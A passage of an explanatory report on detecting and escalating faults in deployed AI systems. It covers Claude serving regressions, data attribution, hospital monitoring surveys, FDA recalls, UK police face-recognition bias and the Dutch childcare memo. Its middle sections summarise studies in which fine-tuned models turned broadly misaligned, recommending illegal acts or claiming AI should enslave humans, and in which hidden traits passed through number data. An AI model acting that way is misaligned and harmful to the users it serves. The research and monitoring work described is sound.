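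Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't start investigating until late August. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall score on a quality test by just 0.16 points, even if the misrouted replies had scored 20 points lower.

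Privacy rules also slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked random and did not suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

The compiler fault was especially hard to reproduce. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, so a single comparison with a reference copy would have been a poor test. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish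 working from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a similar decline in spring 2026 to three changes in the product built around the model. The API was unaffected, which helped narrow the search.

| Date of change | What changed | Effect | Date of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
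| 26 March | Software meant to delete old reasoning once, after an idle hour, went on deleting it at every turn | The agent became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | The system prompt limited the length of replies | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

Engineers found the effect of the length limit by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests than they had used before release. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. The deletion fault took over a week to identify, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle and partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff.

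Anthropic deliberately changed the reasoning effort to make replies faster, and accepted slightly lower scores in its own tests. The change was not a software fault, and checking the model against a reference copy with the same setting would have found nothing wrong.

Outsiders can collect useful evidence in such a case without access to the company's software. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's later account, although the company did not confirm all her claims. She could tell from her data when the agent's behaviour changed, but proving the cause required evidence from inside Anthropic.

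### Tracing an output to training examples

If the serving software and instructions are sound, the cause may lie in the training data. Data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples are responsible for an output. The ideal test would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example *z* and an output *z′*, the score is

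$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *L* is the loss, and ∇*L* is its gradient, which lists how a small increase in each parameter would change the loss. If the two gradients are similar, training on the example also makes the output more likely. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives more weight to parameter changes that barely affect how well the model fits the rest of its data.

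In a model with two parameters, the output's gradient might be (1, 2) and a training example's (2, 1). Without *H*, the score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. If the loss curves four times as sharply for the first parameter as for the second, the first product counts a quarter as much and the score is 2.5. A positive score means removing the example should make the output less likely.

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. It also measures the effect of only one example at a time. If 500 examples teach the same habit, removing any one of them may change nothing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns of this weakness. It checked influence scores by training 270 small models, each with different groups of data left out, which would have been impractical with larger models.

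Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the training examples behind a model's behaviour. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For the cases that only the full model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained that pattern or fact. At best, the share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35% in one body of text and 26% in another.

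Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For instance, a model might learn about "himself" partly from "the boy hurt his knee". A keyword search found suitable sentences for the reflexives every time, but it did worse than influence functions on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns. The experiments took 1,730 hours of graphics-processor time, including failed runs, for models far smaller than commercial ones. An investigator should therefore try a text search first and treat high influence scores as leads.

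Text search is also much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages of a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), in about 4.5 seconds per reply. The tool sorts every position in the data beforehand, alphabetically by the text that starts there, so it can find a passage without reading all the data, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

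Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not necessarily a cause. When a language model rated the relevance of the first document the tool displayed, on a scale from 0 to 3, the average score was 1.82. The search can also fail when a model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after the variables in a piece of code were renamed, the tool often failed to rank the true source first, except for very short passages. Both approaches also require the training data, which a deployer who buys access to a commercial model usually doesn't have.

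### When the data do not resemble the behaviour

OpenAI could search for "goblin" because the word appeared in the training examples. In other cases, the data that caused the behaviour may contain nothing that resembles it.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers each contained a security weakness and no comment on it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions that mostly had nothing to do with programming, compared with 0% before this training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Some answers recommended illegal acts or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

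In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The insecure code was identical with and without such a request, so it cannot be the whole cause. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind an answer matters. A model trained on examples of an assistant secretly giving users dangerous code may learn to behave like a harmful assistant in general.

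In another experiment, Betley and colleagues had a model write number sequences under instructions to be evil, then removed the instructions and used the sequences as training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them also gave harmful answers, most often when the question was formatted like the training data. A deployer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions could underestimate the problem.

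Gradients can reveal some links of this kind that the text does not. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. They left out the Hessian and used only the network's last four blocks of layers, which made the method fast enough to process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Guessing would rank an insecure example above a secure one 50% of the time. The method did so 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another. The second result would be little help to an investigator who didn't already know which examples to suspect.

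Retraining is a stronger test. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were harmful. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 random seeds for each condition.

| Examples removed | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
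| A random 20% | Barely changed |
| The 20% with the highest influence scores | About 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence scores | Almost 55% |

The scores are informative, since the three removals had different effects. But removing the most influential fifth left most of the misalignment. Even the least influential examples caused some misalignment, so a developer who knows that a whole dataset contains bad advice would do better to discard all of it. An ordinary classifier for harmful text can help identify such advice. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice, the classifier told them apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for influence scores.

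The data may not be the only cause. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that claims about which data are most harmful often overlook training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. A developer who changes the data and these settings together can't tell which change fixed the problem.

Training data can also pass on a trait that is not visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only sequences in a strict numerical format, which excluded any mention of owls, and trained a second model, the student, on them. According to the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the student then named the owl as its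 favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference showed no such change. The method also transmitted misalignment.

Neither a text search nor a content filter would find the cause in such a case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared the same base model, the model both started from. So a developer who suspects this cause could generate equivalent data using a model with a different base, retrain on that data, and see whether the trait disappears. This is possible only if the developer has recorded which model wrote each dataset. It is unknown how often the effect causes faults in commercial models. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits tested were simple.

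### When to act before the cause is known

An investigation can take weeks, and the fault keeps causing harm in the meantime. A deployer should contain the fault before tracing its cause if the likely harm during the investigation outweighs the disadvantages of containment, allowing for the chance that containment won't work. At the benefit office, the 700 weekly applications on the suspect form produce 91 false flags, about 59 more than they would at the other forms' rate. If managers treat the harm from each false flag as equivalent to ten hours of staff time, as before, the harm from the excess is equivalent to about 590 hours a week.

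If clerks could copy those 700 applications onto another form by hand in three minutes each, the work would take 35 hours a week. It would be worthwhile if the chance that the form was to blame were greater than about 6%. The office wouldn't need to know which field the software was losing, or even whether it was losing one. A drop in false flags would also be evidence about the cause.

Rolling back an update is often the easiest way to contain a fault that began with it, provided that someone with the authority to order the rollback is available. Anthropic reversed its change to text selection on Sonnet 4 even though its engineers had failed to reproduce the fault on that model. This was reasonable because they had already seen the fault on another model and reversing the change had little downside. Before it had a full explanation, OpenAI likewise withdrew the GPT-4o update that had made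 the model flatter users. A rollback cannot contain a fault that was already present in the earlier version.

Containment can also make the cause harder to find. If a deployer reverses five changes at once and the fault disappears, any of the five could be responsible. Before acting, staff should save examples of the fault and the exact versions, instructions and settings that produced them, so they can reproduce it later on a test system.

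A temporary fix also needs a label and a review date. The instruction about goblins in Codex suppresses a tendency that GPT-5.5 still has, so anyone who deletes the instruction without knowing its purpose could cause the behaviour to reappear. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround did more damage because it hid a second fault until engineers removed the workaround eight months later.

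## Who is in a position to notice, and do they look?

To trace false flags to a faulty form, the benefit office needs the officers' decisions, the completed forms and the records that reached the model. A deployer that buys its model from a vendor may have only the decisions and the forms, while the vendor has only the records.

### What each party can see

A developer knows how it trained a model and which version is running, but often doesn't know what happens after the model answers. According to a 2024 index of developers' openness cited by Rao and colleagues, developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer finds out and tells them. A developer that lets anyone download its model may have no contact with deployers.

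A deployer sees complaints and some outcomes but rarely the training data, and the developer may update the model without telling the deployer. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A deployer may not even know which systems its staff use, because some ask chatbots work questions through personal accounts.

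Hospitals depend heavily on outside developers for AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 81% of which used AI. Of the hospitals using AI, 75% had tools from their electronic records supplier and 88% had tools from other companies. About half also had tools of their own, but the researchers think these were mostly adapted commercial models.

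People affected by a decision usually see only that decision, though they may know something nobody else does, such as what they wrote on a form. Journalists, charities and academics see what they can test for themselves and what the other parties give them.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers of health products should track drift and stability, while hospitals check that the products are safe in clinical use. This division is sensible, but some faults become visible only when developers and hospitals combine their data. They acknowledge that storing data separately may limit monitoring.

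### A fault that no party can establish alone

Suppose the benefit office bought its model from a company that also runs it. The office sends scanned applications, and the company's software turns each one into a record for the model. On one form, the software fails to read the date the applicant's last job ended. The model treats a missing date as a sign of a faulty application.

The office knows that 91 of the 700 weekly applications on this form (13%) are falsely flagged, compared with 4.6% on other forms. But it can't see the records, and people who use this form may have more complicated circumstances. The company can see that the date is missing from 7% of records, and assumes that those applicants left it out. It doesn't receive the officers' decisions, so it can't tell that these records produce unusually many false flags.

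An applicant whom an officer has cleared knows she gave the date but doesn't know that the model never received it. A charity might hear from ten people like her and notice that they all used the same form. But it wouldn't know how many others had used the form without trouble, and testing the system with invented applications would probably be illegal.

The office and the company could establish the cause together if the office looked up the missing dates on the 91 forms and the company added them to the records and reran the model. If the missing dates explain the whole excess, about 59 of the flags should disappear.

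Neither the company that developed the system nor the office using it has much reason to start looking for a problem. The company's figures look normal, and the office's contract may not give it the right to see the records. EU law will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell developers about certain risks, but an office can't report a risk it hasn't recognised.

### What practitioners told NIST

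Rao and colleagues' NIST report, published in March 2026, collects many complaints about such gaps. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, which had 33, 26 and 157 attendees. About 200 attendees were experts from outside the federal government. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments and excerpts from the papers by theme, using six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it checks | Example at the benefit office |
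|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The false-flag rate |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Delays in scoring applications |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Officers who defer to flags |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Fraudsters who learn which answers avoid a flag |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Missing records that the law requires |
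| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Eligible people who stop applying |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers neglect them.

Attendees said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure or what to do after finding something abnormal. A universal standard would be hard to write because the right measures depend on how the system is used.

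Attendees also often complained that they didn't know what developers and deployers should tell each other, or where to report odd model behaviour as opposed to a security weakness. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure can reveal trade secrets or lead to lawsuits.

Monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to review outputs or when an AI agent works on long tasks. One attendee said monitoring features need customers' support, because otherwise customers have no incentive to pay extra for them. Another described waiting months for approval of research with human subjects, even when it was exempt from full review. Attendees also found it hard to hire qualified staff and said privacy rules could conflict with the need to examine a system's logs.

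The report records practitioners' views and does not test any monitoring method. NIST's official summary, *New Report*, describes the report's main contribution as identifying, organising and documenting the challenges. Since the attendees were not a random sample, the number of comments about a problem doesn't show how common it is.

### Do hospitals check their models?

Surveys of American hospitals give better evidence of what deployers do. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares results from 1,696 hospitals in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024. All of them used predictive models built into their electronic records.

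| Check | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after deployment | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

Paige Nong and colleagues reported lower figures in a 2025 *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey. According to MedTech Dive, they found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy using local data, and 44% for bias. These figures are close to the shares of hospitals that checked most or all of their models, so the study probably didn't count hospitals that checked only a few.

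In 2024, most of the hospitals that didn't report a check answered "don't know" rather than no. Of all respondents, 15% didn't know whether models had been checked for accuracy, 21% didn't know about bias and 18% didn't know about monitoring. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. Someone else may have been checking the models, since 74% of hospitals said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluation.

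*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also used the 2024 survey, but included hospitals whose models ran outside the records system. Of 1,752 hospitals with predictive models, 53.3% monitored most or all of their models after deployment, while 32.6% did not carry out any of the three checks on most of their models.

The true figures could well be lower. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and those that take monitoring seriously may have been more willing to answer. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as size and location, but this can't fully correct for that bias. Hospitals also reported on themselves, and one that looked at a month of results could count as having evaluated its model.

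Hospitals with less money and expertise were less likely to evaluate their models, according to the University of Minnesota. Nong, who works there, notes that these hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which may not suit their patients. The hospitals that most need local checks may therefore be the least able to do them.

The share of hospitals with generative AI built into their records systems rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues' study of the 2025 survey gives no figures on whether hospitals check these tools.

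Evidence from elsewhere is mostly descriptive. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* found that evaluation varied in depth and rigour between health systems, with little national or regional coordination. Catalonia was an exception that provided evaluation as a national service, but its arrangements were still at an early stage. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which examined 25 earlier reviews, found that much of the literature was conceptual or focused on implementation, with little long-term evidence from systems in use.

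### Recalls and reports of harm

Recalls of medical devices show how often somebody noticed a fault and acted on it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It found that 43 of them (4.8%) had been recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 108 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

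The count of 182 overstates the number of separate problems, because a recall that covers several devices counts once for each device. The count also includes faults that may have nothing to do with AI, such as physical hazards.

Weak testing may explain some recalls. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices in the first study (30%) had a reported clinical performance study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites an evaluation that found such studies for about half of AI devices overall. This doesn't prove that weak testing led to the recalls, because the recalled devices may have differed in other ways, such as age or type.

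Reports of harm are also uncommon. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of the devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, and recalls of 5.8%. These rates were lower than those for 510(k) devices without AI.

AI devices may be safer than other devices, or their errors may be harder to notice. Staff can tell when a scanner overheats, but if software misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and then nobody will file a report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* says it is unclear how well the FDA's reporting system captures problems specific to AI. Bias is especially unlikely to appear in those reports, since single cases rarely reveal it.

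### Detailed logs and privacy

To investigate a fault, staff need a log of the model's inputs, outputs and version. The log lets them reproduce the fault, find out when it began and identify the people it harmed. Nobody can know beforehand which entries an investigation will need. If an organisation keeps no logs, it may never have to admit that its model was at fault, and a person wrongly refused a benefit may be unable to prove it.

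But a log of everything would store many people's private conversations to catch faults that affect only a few. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relationships, and a data breach, a court order or a change of company policy could expose what they wrote. Removing names does not solve this. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user. They also cite research in which software for detecting personal details mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. People who know that a company keeps everything may also avoid sensitive questions, which would make the logs less representative.

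The case for detailed logs is strong for the benefit model. The office already holds every application, so keeping the model's input record, version and score with the officer's decision would reveal little more about applicants, and it would help anyone who wanted to challenge a flag.

Monitoring chatbots requires more of a compromise with users' privacy. Anthropic's Clio, for example, shows analysts only summaries of groups of similar conversations. Rao and colleagues note that other tools keep the monitoring within the developer's or deployer's organisation and rely on separate privacy safeguards. Companies can also restrict engineers to conversations that users submit as feedback, but such restrictions slowed Anthropic's investigation of its serving faults in 2025.

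Another option is to keep the full text of only a random 1% of replies. A developer whose model gives a million replies a day would store 10,000 of them, which would include a few examples each day of a fault that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies. A benefit office whose chatbot gives 10,000 replies a week would store 100, and would wait more than six months on average for one example. If a user complained about a reply, there would be a 99% chance that the office had no copy. A small deployer would do better to keep all replies for a few weeks, then delete those that nobody has complained about and no grader has flagged.

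Sharing logs between organisations is harder still. The logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and the company may also have promised its business customers not to share them. Invented cases can avoid the problem. The benefit office could complete the suspect form for an imaginary applicant and ask the company what its software had read. This would show at once that the date was missing, but somebody at the office would first have to suspect the form.

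## Who should be told, how fast, and with what power to act?

Suppose an analyst at the benefit office notices that the model wrongly flags applications on one form far more often than on others. She can't change the model, and her manager may not be able to either. Escalation means passing a finding to a named person with the authority to act on it. Pan and colleagues say a failure analysis should cover organisational conditions such as unclear escalation paths, incomplete incident classification and weak change control.

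### The escalation path

Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, requires agencies to have a clear framework for managing problems after deployment. Operators must understand when, why and how to intervene. A workable path has seven steps:

1. Confirm the signal. A second person repeats the calculation, on fresh data if there is time, and looks for simple errors such as a duplicated file. This step needs a time limit, because anyone who dislikes a finding can always ask for more checks.
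2. Rate its severity.
3. Notify the owner, a named person who can restrict or suspend the model. The owner needs a deputy who can act during absences.
4. Contain the harm.
5. Investigate the cause, repair it and test the repair.
6. Correct past decisions that the fault affected.
7. Close the case with a written review of what happened, who knew and when, and whether the repair worked.

The order can change. If the software is stopping payments to eligible people, staff should contain the fault first and confirm the details afterwards. Any legal duty to inform a regulator applies at the same time as these steps.

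A severity rating depends on how badly the fault harms each person, how many people it affects, whether the office can undo the harm, and whether the harm is continuing. It is safer to let serious or irreversible harm set a minimum rating, however few people it affects, than to add up points for each factor. With points alone, a one-day delay for thousands of people could outscore a wrongly refused payment that leads to an eviction. The office might use a scale like this one.

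| Rating | Example | Owner must know within | If the owner doesn't decide in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The software is stopping payments to eligible people | One hour | Staff on duty suspend the model |
| High | One form is causing dozens of unnecessary checks a week | One working day | The proposed containment starts |
| Moderate | A fault that has ended delayed some decisions by a few days | One week | The deputy decides |
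| Low | A score differs from the documentation but affects no decision | One month | Nothing changes |

The last column matters most because, without a default action, the model keeps running whenever an owner is busy, absent or reluctant to choose. The default should be easy to reverse, since it may start before anyone senior has considered it.

### A report for the benefit office

The analyst's report should let the owner decide without a meeting. It has to give both the number of applications and the number of false flags. This one uses four weeks of applications that officers have finished checking.

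| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | By noon on Wednesday, approve copying all applications on form B onto form A by hand, which will take 35 staff hours a week. Without a decision, copying starts on Thursday. |
| Severity | High. The checks delay payments, and the fault is continuing. |
| Rate | The model falsely flagged 364 of 2,800 applications on form B (13.0%, 95% range 11.8% to 14.2%) and 1,696 of 37,200 on other forms (4.6%, range 4.3% to 4.8%). The excess is about 59 false flags a week (range 50 to 68). |
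| People affected | Everyone who uses form B. One group submits 5% of all applications but has 29% of the excess false flags, because its members use this form more. |
| Examples | Five applications drawn at random from the 364, with names removed. |
| Versions | The version numbers of the model, the scanning software and the form. None has changed since release. |
| Rival explanations | People who use form B may have more complicated circumstances, or officers may judge the form differently. Copying will help to test the first explanation. |

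On Monday morning the analyst sends this to the head of monitoring, who repeats the count and forwards it that afternoon to the model's owner, the head of benefit processing. The head of monitoring also tells the supplier, the complaints team and the officers who check flags. The supplier replies that its own figures look normal. This causes no delay, because the owner can change how the office handles forms, or suspend the model, without the supplier's consent. She approves the copying on Tuesday and says she will suspend the model if the flagged share of these applications hasn't fallen within a week.

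The model scores the copied applications the same day, so she can see an effect without waiting four weeks for officers' decisions. If it flags them about as often as other applications, the form was probably the cause. If it keeps flagging them at the old rate, the applicants' circumstances are the more likely cause.

The office and the supplier can then trace the fault to the date that the scanning software fails to read. If the model has been running for 40 weeks, about 2,400 people have faced an unnecessary check. After the repair, the office should tell them and compensate them for any loss that the delay caused. A different officer should also review the form B applications that officers refused after a flag. Before anyone retrains the model, staff should mark the affected records so that it doesn't learn from them.

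### Ways to contain a fault

Copying forms is a narrow remedy that depends on knowing roughly where the fault lies. The office has broader remedies, but each can cause its own harm.

| Means | What it would do at the office | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of every application | Everyone faces the same check | 5,000 staff hours a week, and delays for all applicants |
| A higher threshold for flags | Fewer sound applications get flagged | More faulty applications get through |
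| Rollback to an earlier version | Nothing, because the fault dates from release | The return of faults that the update had repaired |
| Shutdown | The model's errors stop | The office loses its correct flags too |

Human review, the usual first suggestion, helps more where a model's output takes effect automatically. At the benefit office, an officer already reviews every flag, and the harm is the unnecessary review. If the office shut the model down, it could check a random sample of applications instead. That would treat all groups alike but probably find fewer faulty applications per check.

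Containing a fault often burdens people other than those the fault was harming. In British police face recognition, the people burdened by containment had much more say than the people harmed by the fault.

### A stricter threshold that lasted briefly

British police compare pictures of unknown suspects, such as CCTV stills, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how closely each photograph resembles the picture and returns those that score above a threshold.

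The Home Office commissioned a test of the software, described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs. The database included the volunteer's own photograph in only some searches. In the rest, any match was false.

| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, all volunteers | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
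|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match in the test but also lost about seven in every 100 correct ones. A false match can lead police to investigate someone in the database who resembles the suspect.

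The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to the minister Sarah Jones's written answer to Parliament (Jones (2026), in *Police*). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises an official inspection, instead reports that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. Both accounts confirm the reversal, but it is unclear how long the stricter setting was in force.

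The council's documents show that forces objected to the higher threshold because it cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Those figures include wrong matches as well as right ones, so they don't show how many right matches were lost. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removed mostly wrong matches, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 removed mostly right ones. CCTV pictures are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so right matches in real searches may score lower and be lost at a lower threshold. Investigators could have followed up a sample of the lost matches to see how many were right, and the choice of threshold should have been based on the result.

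The complaints came from officers who had lost leads. People whom the software wrongly matched would rarely have known about it, and the data-protection regulator, the ICO, couldn't object on their behalf. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) says the regulator had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. When the findings came out that month, the Home Office and the council would not say which threshold was in use. The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, which it said could run without significant differences between groups.

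It is still unknown whether the bias led to a wrongful arrest. Forces had reported none from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectors could not be certain either way. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that police arrested a man in Southampton after a false match to a burglary 100 miles away, but it attributes the match to Thames Valley Police's software, so the case may not involve the national database.

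An organisation should make it harder to lift a containment measure than the council apparently did. Whoever wants to lift the measure should have to state in writing what problems it has caused and what will protect people instead. Someone who doesn't benefit from the system's output should also have to agree.

### Why people miss warnings or trust the machine

The Home Office's answer to the bias was human review, in which a trained operator and then an investigator must examine every possible match. Experiments cast doubt on how much protection this provides.

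In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists were not treating real patients, and the experimenters planted more errors than a useful product should make, so the rates may not carry over to clinics or police stations. Still, the effect was large, and experience reduced it but did not eliminate it.

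People can also stop looking for problems themselves when they have a machine to detect them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that usually announced important events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students without it. A benefit office with an automatic alarm runs a similar risk if its staff stop reading complaints.

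*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, says that less experienced investigators didn't always know they had to corroborate a face recognition match through further enquiries. Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds of the database users who answered a Home Office survey could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, although only 13% of eligible users took part. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

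Audits should reveal how often that happens, but few forces could show they had done them properly. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. Two had audited that many and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't open the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

Too many warnings cause a different failure, alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one shown during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient. But it didn't decline steadily after the health centres introduced a new reminder, and it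 was unrelated to how many patients a clinician saw. The study was observational, so the advice may have been less suitable for the patients who triggered many reminders. Still, the results suggest that the number and repetitiveness of alerts matter more than how long staff have been receiving them. An owner at the benefit office should therefore receive one report about form B, with updates, rather than a new alarm every week for each group that uses it.

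### The memo that went missing

Even a clear warning that reaches managers can fail. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded that they repay tens of thousands of euros. Writers on AI frequently cite the affair because the authority also used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The best-known internal warning, however, was about how the authority had conducted a fraud investigation, not about the model.

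PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), commissioned by the Dutch finance ministry, traces the memo's warning through the organisation. The fraud investigation, known as CAF-11, began with local health-service reports that supposedly pointed to fraud around a childminding agency. In March 2017 the highest Dutch administrative court ruled for one of the parents. Two days later Sandra Palmen, who coordinated professional standards in the benefits department, wrote a memo calling for a settlement with the parents and compensation.

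The memo reached the department's managers within days. One of them called it important but asked for a change to the sentence in which Palmen said she would have advised against fighting the court case. The managers discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up two working groups. One redesigned the decision process and finished its charts in June 2018. The other negotiated with the parents' lawyer but insisted that parents first hand over evidence, and the talks failed. The managers responded to the memo but did not carry out its main recommendation.

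The memo then became almost impossible to find. It had no date, addressee, author's name or signature, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary for filing. In late 2018, auditors looking for papers on the case searched by file and folder name and missed it. On 4 June 2019 the responsible minister, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier, and Palmen sent the memo to a colleague. Officials mentioned it in a draft briefing sheet, but three days later they replaced the sheet with one on another subject. Interviewees suggested that officials replaced it because the warning had never reached the top of the organisation. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, received the memo only in November 2020, during its inquiry into the affair.

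A later minister accepted in Ministerie van Financiën's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022) that faster action on the memo could have prevented much misery. A date, a named recipient and a deadline would have made it much harder for the organisation to lose track of a request it had never answered, though they would not have forced the managers to compensate anyone.

### A pause at OpenAI

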